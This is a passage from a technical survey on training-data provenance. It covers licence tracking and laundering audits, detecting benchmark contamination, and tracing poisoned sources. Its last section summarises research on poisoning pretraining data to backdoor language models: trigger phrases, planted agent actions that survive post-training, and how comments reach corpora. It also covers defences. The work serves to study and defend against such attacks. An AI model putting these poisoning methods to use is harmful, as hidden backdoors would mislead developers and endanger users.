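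The bundles should stay small if the builder leaves attribution names in the lineage. Oderinwale and colleagues found only 99 combinations of their 13 features among the licences they profiled, and the ten most common combinations covered 57.5% of them.

### An earlier licence algebra

Kishor, Seneviratne and Giansiracusa (2013), in *Policy Aware Geospatial Data*, proposed an algebra for people who combine map data from several providers. In its simple form, each licence term is one bit, and a combined dataset has every term that any of its parts has. Combining a no-derivatives dataset with a non-commercial one therefore gives a dataset with both terms. Some terms are incompatible, so they also drew up a table of 12 categories. Each cell shows the licence for a combination, or an X if the two can't be combined. The cell for CC BY-SA with CC BY-NC has an X, which agrees with the bundles.

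The table has no operation for alternatives, so it can't evaluate x. Its results also depend on how datasets are grouped, which would matter in a pipeline with many stages, although Kishor and colleagues state that grouping makes no difference. Combining CC BY-NC with CC BY-ND gives X (incompatible), even though the simple form allows that combination. If an X stays an X, adding a CC BY-NC-ND dataset changes nothing. But combining the CC BY-ND and CC BY-NC-ND datasets first gives CC BY-NC-ND, and adding the CC BY-NC dataset leaves that result unchanged, so the same three sources are usable.

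Kishor and colleagues' idea of distributing a separate licence file with the data is still sensible. A table is also easier for a lawyer to check than a set of rules, but a builder who uses one should have a program test every triple of categories for this fault, which takes only 1,728 checks for 12 categories.

### How reliable the labels are

All these calculations start from licence labels, which several audits have found to be poor. Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. Annotators looked for a licence that each dataset's creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified, and the annotators reduced that share to 30%. Of the Hugging Face labels they analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the creators' licence, often a more permissive one. If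 a label is too permissive, taking the minimum can launder the data by dropping restrictions that the creators imposed.

A follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced 3,916 datasets back to the websites and models behind them. In the text datasets, 21% of tokens were under a non-commercial or academic licence, but 99.8% had some non-commercial restriction on at least one source. The gap is large mainly because many of these datasets contain output from OpenAI's models or others whose terms forbid competing uses. Pretraining corpora contain more ordinary web text, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows why m needs its own terms.

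Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether repositories labelled with a licence contain the files it requires. They assembled 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application, and selected those in which all three were labelled with a common permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences allow redistribution only with the licence text and copyright notice, so the researchers scanned each repository for both. Of 1,015 datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, compared with 8.1% of applications. The few datasets that had both the text and a notice were linked to models 58 times, and the model's repository kept the dataset's notice in 16 of those cases.

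If a dataset is labelled MIT but lacks the licence text, the label may still be correct, since the author may well have meant to use that licence. But downstream users can't pass on a notice that the dataset never included. A corpus builder should therefore store each source's licence text and notice along with its label when collecting it.

In their study of laundering, Jewitt and colleagues traced licence labels through 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had a definite one in 88.8% of cases. Where all three had a known licence, permissive terms carried through from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but share-alike terms did so in only 4.7% (739 of 15,678). Of the 4,849 chains that began with the Wikipedia dataset, the nearest equivalent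 to source a, 86 preserved its terms to the end.

These figures measure labels and don't establish violations. It is an open legal question whether a model trained on share-alike text is an adaptation of that text. If the model isn't an adaptation, its publisher may be free to choose another licence. In the study, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset never had. This suggests that confirming the rights to a few popular sources would help most.

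Audits of models alone give similar results. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied eight rules to 908,449 models on Hugging Face and flagged 55.46% of them. They describe the flags as heuristic. One rule covers missing or inconsistent metadata, so the percentage is not an infringement rate. In 8.05% of fine-tuning links, the new model's licence differed from its parent's.

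Filling in missing licence labels may have little effect on the measured share of incompatible licence patterns. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict missing licences and other metadata from a model's configuration file and tags. The number of traceable licence chains rose from 60,965 to 131,356, but the share of incompatible licence patterns rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. However, classifiers trained on existing labels may reproduce errors in those labels. A predicted licence is useful for deciding what to check first, but it does not grant permission.

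### Tracing licences with an agent

Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research automated the tracing. Their agent starts from a dataset's web page, finds its licence terms and the sources and tools used to make it, and repeats the search for each source and tool until it finds no more. It scores every item from 1 to 5 on criteria such as permission to modify the data. For each criterion, the dataset then receives the worst score in its graph. This applies the cautious rule to each criterion separately instead of using a single ranking.

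Of 2,852 datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, only 605 still had an acceptable level of risk after this calculation. Much of the reduction is probably justified, because a dataset that combines several sources needs permission from all of them. But the calculation treats two alternative copies of a source as if the dataset needed both, so it may also reject usable datasets. The derived item looked safer than its source in about 65% of 25,266 direct links, based on the paper's counts, although the paper prints the figure as 62.6%.

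On 216 test datasets, the agent's lists of sources overlapped by 81% on average with a reference list that five legal experts agreed on. Lawyers working alone reached 64%. The agent took 53 seconds and cost $0.29 per dataset, compared with 40 minutes and $207 for a lawyer. That makes it practical to trace thousands of datasets, though not billions of web pages. Errors can also accumulate, because an agent that misses one source also misses the sources it was built from. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, the public description of the system, says that attorneys check the findings but that LG cannot guarantee their accuracy.

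The agent found no licence terms for more than half of the 17,429 items it examined. According to Kim and colleagues' manual review, this was mainly because the terms were not on the web.

### Permissions that change

Permission to crawl a page is separate from the licence on its text. Site owners state their crawling rules in a file called robots.txt, whose format the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2022. The rules apply to named crawlers and addresses, not to purposes, so an owner who wants to allow search engines but not AI training has to list the AI crawlers one by one. Proposed successors let owners state the purpose. An IETF working group began drafting a vocabulary for AI preferences in 2025, and Really Simple Licensing, launched that year, lets owners link from robots.txt to machine-readable licence terms.

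Rules attached to an address don't follow the text to other sites. If the encyclopedia blocks AI crawlers but the mirror allows them, the article still enters the corpus through b. Laundering can therefore affect crawl permissions as well as licences.

A site's terms of service can add conditions. Longpre and colleagues give the example of YouTube, whose terms prohibit outside crawling even when the uploader chose a permissive licence. They leave open whether such terms are enforceable. In the algebra, the licence and the site's permission are joint requirements, so a page labelled a becomes a·p, where p stands for the site's permission at the time of the fetch. Keeping p in the expression, instead of only filtering out forbidden pages, lets an auditor see later what the corpus would lose if that permission turned out to be invalid. Common Crawl archives the robots.txt files it fetches, so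 a builder can look up the rules that applied.

Whether a later licence change affects an old copy depends on the original terms. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so if the crawler fetched the article under CC BY-SA in spring and the site switched to "all rights reserved" in autumn, the spring text stays available under CC BY-SA. The crawl record is the evidence of the earlier licence. Other terms can expire or allow the owner to withdraw permission. Kim and colleagues' criteria include the period of use, the territory and whether the licence is revocable.

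A builder can handle expiry by attaching a period to each bundle. Joint use is allowed only while both periods last. If the blogger's permission runs to the end of 2027 and the model's terms run to June 2027, a document made from both is available until June. When its bundle expires, the builder has to find another permission or remove the document.

### Whether training needs a licence

The law is unsettled on whether training on a copyrighted text requires a licence. In the United States the question usually depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission and that courts assess case by case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Meta won a partial ruling on fair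 use in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2025.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by contrast, a federal district court in February 2025 rejected the fair use defence of Ross, whose legal search tool arguably competed with the service that its training material came from. Other countries apply different rules. Jewitt and colleagues note that the British case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* depended on claims under UK law that have no equivalent of the American fair use test.

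Licence records would still matter if courts came to treat all training as fair use, because a developer who publishes the corpus, or a rewritten document such as v, is also distributing text. The outcome in *Bartz* also depended on how the company had obtained its copies, which a licence label doesn't record. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label. A builder who kept only that permissive label would have had no sign that the books were pirated, so the record needs to include each copy's source as well as its licence terms.

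## Finding benchmark contamination that text matching misses

Corpus builders usually look for contamination by searching their text for the wording of test questions. This finds copies but misses documents in which the same question is worded differently.

### The usual check

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for web-scale text, uses the standard method for detecting contamination. For each test question, it takes every 50-character string that begins at the start of a word and looks for that string in the corpus. The more of these strings it finds, the higher the question's contamination level. It doesn't search for the answers, because an answer can be as short as a single number, which would match almost anywhere.

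In the example corpus, text matching finds the blog post e, and the builder removes it. But the synthetic document w stays if the model m reworded the benchmark question. The provenance record gives w the polynomial m·d·e, so setting e to zero removes both documents.

The builder still needs matching to find a reason to suspect e, but can then use the record to find everything made from e. A builder could instead run the match before giving m any pages, but that works only for benchmarks that exist by then and for rewriting that the builder controls. Many synthetic documents arrive in datasets that somebody else made.

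### Rewording, translation and rewriting by models

One remedy is to allow small differences in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. It accepts substituted, added or missing words as long as the whole phrase stays close enough to the original. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

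Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test items from seven benchmarks. A looser search flagged 36 more, and the researchers read all 36 and confirmed 29. Of the 29, 18 had small changes such as an extra comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. For example, one test question gives the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11, and the corpus has the same puzzle with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. Finding so few more is weak evidence that rewording is rare, because the search tool compares word by word and can't match even "U.S." with "United States".

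Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched by meaning rather than matching text in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They examined a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, which is used after pretraining to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They converted each passage and test item into a vector and selected the passages closest to each item. A language model then judged whether a passage contained the same task, a more general version of it, or the insight needed to solve it. The model identified at least one such passage for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

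The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs, including the 13-word match used for GPT-3 and the full pipelines for *Olmo 3* and Claude Opus 4.5. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the methods together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. These figures are low partly because the Olmo developers had already removed many of the easy cases when they decontaminated the data. Yet one post-training dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The developers have since fixed this error.

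Translation removes all the shared wording. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four models on English questions plus Arabic translations of test items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. All four models scored higher in English as the share of translated items rose from none to all, with Mistral going from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two methods for detecting memorised English text from a model's behaviour mostly missed the exposure. No training run used the same amount of Arabic material from other questions for comparison, so extra practice may explain part of the gain.

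Rewriting by models can hide test items in the same way. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a small model to turn web pages into maths problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens. To test whether such rewriting increases contamination, they took samples of 5 billion tokens and flagged any document that shared a run of ten words with a test item. The rewritten text averaged 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 for the source pages. The rate varied with the rewriting model, from 633 for Falcon 3 to 858 for Llama 3.2.

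Niklaus and colleagues cite the lower average as evidence that leaked test items do not explain their models' higher benchmark scores. It shows that rewriting did not multiply verbatim test text. But turning a paragraph into a table breaks up runs of ten words, so the count would probably fall even if the answers were still there. The method can also produce false positives, because a page and a test item may share ten words by quoting the same text. A better test would start with the source pages that match a test item and check whether their rewritten versions still give the answer. This test requires a link from each rewritten document to its source page.

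### Tracing datasets through their documentation

Such links are easy to keep within one pipeline, but developers also build on datasets from other groups, whose sources may be scattered across papers, web pages and code repositories. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language-model agents to reconstruct these connections for post-training datasets. They started with 83 popular datasets for mathematics, code, science and general use. For each dataset, the agents follow four steps:

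1. A sourcing agent reads the dataset's page on Hugging Face and finds related papers, blog posts and code repositories.
2. Extracting agents fetch these documents and remove irrelevant parts.
3. Tracing agents identify the datasets that went into this one, leaving out any that its developers used only for evaluation or comparison. For each source they record the type of derivation, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence.
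4. An aggregation agent merges the findings, matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers and drops any source that is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it.

The agents then repeat the process for each source, stopping at datasets that have no known sources or that date from before 2020. This produces a derivation graph with 430 datasets and 971 links. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes an earlier version from the same laboratory, which started from 70 datasets and reached 411, with 941 links. OpenDataArena is a public platform that ranks post-training datasets by how well models perform after training on them, and includes a tool for browsing the graph.

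The graph shows when a dataset includes the same source twice. For example, open-instruct-v1 includes the Self-Instruct dataset directly and again through Alpaca, which was built from Self-Instruct. Li and colleagues measured a redundancy rate of 46.48% in open-instruct-v1, counting only exact repeats of whole entries. Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had rates above 1%.

The same links can carry test items from one dataset to the next. Li and colleagues report leaks from five benchmarks into 19 datasets, but their detailed results list 19 dataset-benchmark pairs involving only 15 datasets. The clearest case of indirect leakage is Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset that does not list the benchmark Omni-MATH as a source. It was built partly from two datasets that include Omni-MATH problems, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified, and it contains 1,672 of the benchmark's 4,406 items (37.95%).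 If each item appears once, they make up only about 0.13% of Caco's 1.3 million entries.

The agents inferred the graph from documents, so they could not find sources that a dataset's developers had not documented. When a description was vague, the agents sometimes recorded "direct inclusion" by default, which overstates the risk of leakage if the developers used the source only as inspiration. Experts reviewed the links with low confidence scores, so they would have missed wrong links with high scores. The paper reports no error rate for the graph.

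Errors also compound along a path. One path in the graph runs through four links from the benchmark TheoremQA to the dataset DeepMath-103K. If agents had an 80% chance of finding each link, they would recover the whole path only 41% of the time. The 80% figure is plausible because the source lists from Kim and colleagues' licence-tracing agent matched those of legal experts at a similar rate.

### A path is not proof of a leak

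A link between two datasets shows only that test items could have passed from one to the other, because the second dataset may have used only part of the first. For example, 14 datasets in the graph draw on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with separate training and test questions. A dataset that took only the training questions is linked to GSM8K without being contaminated by it.

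Li and colleagues list paths for 32 pairs of a benchmark and a dataset, but report exact matches for only 19. For instance, OpenHermes-2.5 contains 456 of the 690 items in the science benchmark SciBench. Paths lead from OpenHermes-2.5 to WebInstructSub and DeepMath-103K, yet the paper reports no SciBench matches in either. The developers of those two datasets may have left the test items out, or a model may have rewritten them.

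The study can't show which, because the authors used exact matching to count leaked items. They argue that tracing is more robust than text comparison when data has been rewritten, which is reasonable because a documented link survives any change of wording. But they counted only verbatim copies, so the study doesn't measure how well the graph finds reworded leaks.

Document-level tracing narrows the search. A dataset-level link would make all 1.3 million entries in Caco suspect, whereas a document-level record would identify the entries made from a particular test item. But somebody has to keep that record while building the dataset. Dataset-level tracing needs only ordinary documentation, so an outsider can do it years later.

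The difference matters even more for pretraining. Post-training datasets often have a short list of named sources, so a path between two datasets is informative. Most pretraining corpora draw on Common Crawl, which could contain any benchmark question posted online. A dataset-level graph would therefore connect nearly every public benchmark to nearly every corpus, and only links between documents would help.

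### Choosing candidates, then comparing items

Matching and tracing work best together. A builder with document-level links can proceed as follows:

1. Search the original pages for the wording of each test item, allowing small changes, and note which page matched which item.
2. Follow the links forward from each matching page to every document made from it.
3. Ask a language model whether each of those documents still gives away the item that its source page matched.
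4. Have a person read the documents that the model flags.

Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, and 1,000 of them reveal a question from a 500-question benchmark. Of these, 200 quote the question and 800 reword it. Recorded links connect 700 of the 800 to a matching page, and the other 100 have no recorded link. The matching pages also have 9,300 clean descendants, in which the rewriting model left out the question.

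These numbers are invented, but Spiesberger and colleagues provide error rates for the third step. They labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared the labels with their model's judgements. The model recognised at least 96% of the pairs with identical or equivalent tasks, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Using those two limits as the rates, and assuming that word matching raises no false alarms, gives these counts:

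| Method | Contaminated documents found | Missed | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching alone | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Matching, plus all descendants of matching pages | 900 | 100 | 9,300 |
| Matching, plus descendants that the model flags | 872 | 128 | 512 |

Removing every descendant finds the most contamination but discards 9,300 clean documents. The comparison step misses another 28 contaminated documents but reduces the number of clean documents flagged to 512. The model then flags 1,184 documents in all, few enough for people to read and clear the false alarms.

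The links also reduce the number of comparisons. Checking every document against every question would take 5 billion comparisons, but each descendant only needs to be checked against the question its source page matched, which takes about 10,000 if each page matched one question.

The model may do worse on heavier rewriting. When one task was only part of the other, it missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs. At a 30.4% miss rate, it would find 487 of the 700 linked documents instead of 672.

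If only dataset-level links are available, every entry in a downstream dataset becomes a candidate. Comparing Caco with Omni-MATH would then take 5.7 billion comparisons. A vector search can first pick out the closest entries for each test item, as Spiesberger and colleagues did. They needed about two days on eight high-end processors to convert 260 gigabytes of text into vectors. At that rate, a ten-trillion-token corpus with 40 terabytes of text would take the same processors about ten months. A large developer could afford that, but many outside auditors could not, so it makes sense to use the graph to choose which datasets to search.

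### The same task without a common source

Some of the 100 documents without a link may have no connection to the benchmark. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Spiesberger and colleagues found a different function in the training data that does the same thing. Programmers write such functions all the time, so whoever wrote this one probably never saw the benchmark. If so, a complete provenance record would correctly show no path between the two.

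Training on equivalent tasks can still raise a benchmark score. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including 500 reworded versions of items from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half of MuSR, the models scored about 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the reworded items. The reworded items made up 5% of the training examples, a large share for one benchmark, but each item appeared about as often as the researchers estimate a typical MBPP problem does in real training data.

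Such gains may not all be misleading. When the researchers trained a model on reworded MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least some of what it learned was useful beyond MBPP. Removing every equivalent exercise from a corpus would also remove much of the ordinary material from which a model learns to program.

Provenance lets builders remove documents that descend from a test item and keep exercises that people wrote independently. For the independent exercises, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark beside the main one, because a gain on only one suggests that the model learned that test's particular kind of question.

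## Tracing poisoned sources and removing what came from them

The links that lead from a test question to its rewordings also lead from a poisoned source to everything made from it. They can't show which source is poisoned, because a planted comment and a genuine one have the same kind of annotation. A builder has to learn that some other way, such as from a site owner who reports a break-in or from a model that misbehaves.

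### Removing one comment

Suppose the stranger's comment on the forum page, d2, turns out to be poison. The extractor kept it, so the model m read it together with the article d1 and the blog post e when it wrote w. Suppose m also wrote a summary, u, from the article alone. With separate letters for the two parts of the forum page, the builder can remove the comment and nothing else:

| Document | Annotation | Setting d2 to zero | Setting the whole page d to zero |
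|---|---|---|---|
| x, merged encyclopedia article | a + b | stays | stays |
| Government page | c | stays | stays |
| Forum article | d1 | stays | lost |
| Forum comment | d2 | lost | lost |
| Blog post | e | stays | stays |
| w, synthetic document | m·d1·d2·e | lost | lost |
| u, synthetic summary | m·d1 | stays | lost |

The builder can replace w by running m again on the article and the blog post, which gives a new document annotated m·d1·e. With only a page-level record, the builder would have to remove the whole page and so lose the article and its summary, which are both clean.

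The builder also has to account for copies, as with the mirror's copy of the encyclopedia article. If deduplication merged d2 with an identical comment h2 from another site, the builder has to set both to zero. Passage hashes find only identical copies, so finding reworded ones requires a search by meaning. These steps don't change a model that has already trained on the comment.

### Pages that change after someone lists them

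Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the content can change between listing and download. For example, a domain may lapse, and its new owner can put anything at the old address. They studied ten such datasets, most of which pair images with captions. In 2023, $60 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

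One remedy is for the publisher to list a cryptographic hash of each file, so that users can discard any file that no longer matches. Six datasets adopted it. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a strict check would discard 62% of the images still available. Looser hashes that ignore small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a malicious image that still matches.

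Builders who work from Common Crawl's stored pages avoid this problem, since they all get the copy that the crawler saved. A hash of the fetched bytes lets them detect later changes to that copy. It can't reveal poisoned text that was already on the page at the first crawl, because the hash was computed with that text included.

Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots, and a snapshot taken before the revert keeps the bad edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could affect 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if nothing else stopped them, though they expect editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. They suggest holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' reverts before release. By their estimate, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the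 share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They know of no trusted copy of Common Crawl's pages and no editor who could check them, so the general web has no equivalent defense.

A crawl record becomes useful when the builder learns that a page was bad. If a domain changed hands in March, the builder can set the later fetches to zero and keep the earlier ones. Similarly, a builder who stored each Wikipedia article's revision number could use the public edit history to check years later whether editors had reverted that revision.

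### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data usually measured the poison as a share of the corpus, often 0.1%. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated one of those results in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about 235 million poisoned tokens out of 210 billion. If the necessary share were constant, larger corpora would be harder to poison.

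Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

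Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the effect survives post-training. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. A planted harmful action survived every later stage. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the strongest version made the 4-billion-parameter model take the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts with the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With only 2,500 planted documents and a different trigger, the effect remained on 1.4% of prompts, though this comes from a single training run. Builders therefore can't rely on post-training to remove the effects of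 a poisoned corpus.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for text posted in public comments. They replaced comments in stored Common Crawl pages with test messages, so that nothing went onto a live website, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools of the *Olmo 3* corpus. Their estimate has three factors:

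- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments.
- 71.9% of the test messages on those pages survived text extraction.
- 5.5% of the pages that reached the filters passed them.

Multiplying these factors gives 0.13% of attempted insertions. That share of Common Crawl's documents would be more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the *Olmo 3* corpus. The estimate may be too high for anonymous posters, since the first factor counts every page with comments. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown of such pages by platform, fewer than a quarter accepted comments without an account. Other developers' filters could also give a different result. The filters in this test evaluated whole documents, so a planted comment passed whenever the page around it was good enough.

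When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase poisoned pages, 65.3% of the planted claims survived, compared with about 1% of the artificial strings, such as random characters. If d2 makes a false claim in ordinary prose, w probably repeats it in new words that a text search would miss. The annotation m·d1·d2·e flags w whether or not the claim survived. At the 65.3% rate, about a third of the documents flagged for a planted claim would no longer contain it, but discarding them loses little if the builder can generate replacements from the clean inputs.

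Graf and colleagues also trained models on poison that favoured one company over a competitor. Poison making up 0.001% of tokens shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 11.2 percentage points, but only 2.3 points remained after clean instruction training. That training removed more of the effect from their larger models than from their smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Neither result can be generalized to all poisoning, because Graf and colleagues planted a general preference while Hu and colleagues planted a fixed action with a trigger.

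### Why averages hide the problem

Builders often decide whether to trust text by site or by dataset. A forum with a million pages and 250 planted comments is 99.975% clean, so its average score would be excellent. In a corpus the size of *Olmo 3*, 250 documents are one in every 39 million. Filters have the same problem, since a filter that catches 90% of 2,500 planted documents still leaves 250.

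The ordered scale of risk avoids averaging over inputs, so if d2 is high-risk, w is too, however safe the other inputs are. But a merged document takes the lowest level among its copies, which makes sense only if the copies are independent. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar test, trusting content only if it appears on many different websites. That test would wrongly count the mirror site as an independent source for the encyclopedia article it copied.

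Risk levels therefore need to apply to passages, and the record has to distinguish a site's own text from what visitors added. Graf and colleagues propose filtering comments separately from the main text, lowering the weight of pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls to find new comments. They haven't tested these measures. The extractor could support separate filtering by labelling each passage as main text or comment. At one byte per passage and ten passages per document, the labels for 9.7 billion documents would add about 0.1 TB to the 3.4 TB estimated for the rest of the record.

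### Testing data in groups

Provenance can also help a builder find a bad source, if the poison has a measurable effect. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) groups the training data by a feature in its provenance record, such as the device or account that supplied it. The method trains one model with each group's data and one without it, and discards the group if the model without it does better on a set of trusted examples. Testing groups requires fewer training runs than testing one example at a time, and it makes the effect of the poison easier to see.

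A variant works without trusted examples. It splits the data into training and evaluation halves, and tests a source by leaving it out of both. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training half lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poison in the evaluation half counted against the better model. Removing it from both halves raised the accuracy to 93%. Provenance is needed to identify which evaluation examples came from the suspect source.

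The method assumes that nobody can forge the provenance record and that the attacker controls only some of the sources. Baracaldo and colleagues used simple classifiers to test the version that relies on trusted examples. In the main experiment, 1,000 data points came from 12 devices, two of them compromised. The attack cut accuracy by about 20%, and the defence recovered nearly all of the loss using 280 trusted examples. In another test, with 100 points per device, the benefit disappeared once half the devices were compromised. With 50 points per device and one device in ten compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%.

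The method would be hard to apply to a pretraining corpus, because data from a million sites would require about a million pretraining runs. A bigger problem is that Baracaldo and colleagues designed it for attacks that reduce overall accuracy, while a backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so comparing models trained with and without the bad source would show no difference unless the tester already knew the trigger. Grouping by site also fails when the poisoned comments are scattered over hundreds of sites, because each group then holds almost no poison. Grouping comments by the account that posted them might work better, but web corpora rarely record the account.

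### Training on separate partitions

Another defence limits the damage from poison that nobody has found. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses a hash to divide the training examples into partitions and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer. A changed example can affect only the model trained on its partition, so an attacker needs many changes to alter the result.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, state the guarantee as a simple condition. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, the result withstands any k changes to the training data as long as

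V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

In the worst case, each change moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With 101 models and a vote of 70 to 31, the gap is 39, so the answer is safe against 19 changes. The guarantee holds even if no one knows which examples are bad. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

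The original work tested image classifiers. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it guaranteed at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images. Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to generated text, where changing one word can change all the words after it. Their version can guarantee that no word in a passage changes, or that a particular harmful phrase doesn't appear. They certified an agent's choice of tool calls (requests to other software) against changes to as much as 0.5% of the dataset. In a separate test on preference data, they certified runs of eight tokens against any change. Both results concern post-training data. Every answer requires running many models, which Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge is slow.

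If the pipeline puts d2 in one partition and ten synthetic documents rewritten from it in ten others, one poisoned comment can change 11 votes. A guarantee against 19 changed documents would then cover only one such comment. To prevent this, the builder could use the provenance record to put a source and everything made from it in the same partition. But w comes from both the forum page and the blog post, so those two pages would have to go together, along with anything else made from either. In a corpus with a lot of rewriting, such groups could grow very large. The builder would also have to ignore the shared letter m when forming these groups, since it would join every synthetic document into one group, and rely on the model itself being clean.

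A more basic obstacle in pretraining is that partitioning leaves each model with too little data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) puts the number of poisoned examples that partitioning can tolerate at roughly N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of examples needed to train one good model. Developers of large models use nearly all the good text they can find, so N/n is small. Withstanding 250 planted documents requires a gap of 501 votes, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. Split among that many models, a ten-trillion-token corpus gives each about 20 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues followed, that is enough for a model with one billion parameters, so the developer would have hundreds of small models instead of one large one. Partitioning is more practical for post-training, where the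 datasets are smaller and each model can start from the same pretrained one, though the guarantee then doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data.

### Tracing back from misbehaviour

After a model misbehaves, an investigator can work backwards from the bad output to the training data that caused it. The method in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) groups the training data by its estimated influence on the bad output, discards groups that did not contribute to it, and repeats until only the responsible examples remain. Shan and colleagues report that, across the attacks they tested on neural networks, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned and that it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

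Some methods look for the contributor responsible for the poisoning instead of the poisoned example. *UTrace* (2024) ranks the owners who supplied data for a shared model by how likely they are to be responsible. The paper tests this on ten attacks and four datasets of images, malware and text, usually with 10 data owners and sometimes with 20. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) looks for malicious contributors in systems where participants keep their data and share only updates to the model. In both cases the list of contributors is known in advance, whereas a web corpus has millions of sites and many more people who comment on them.

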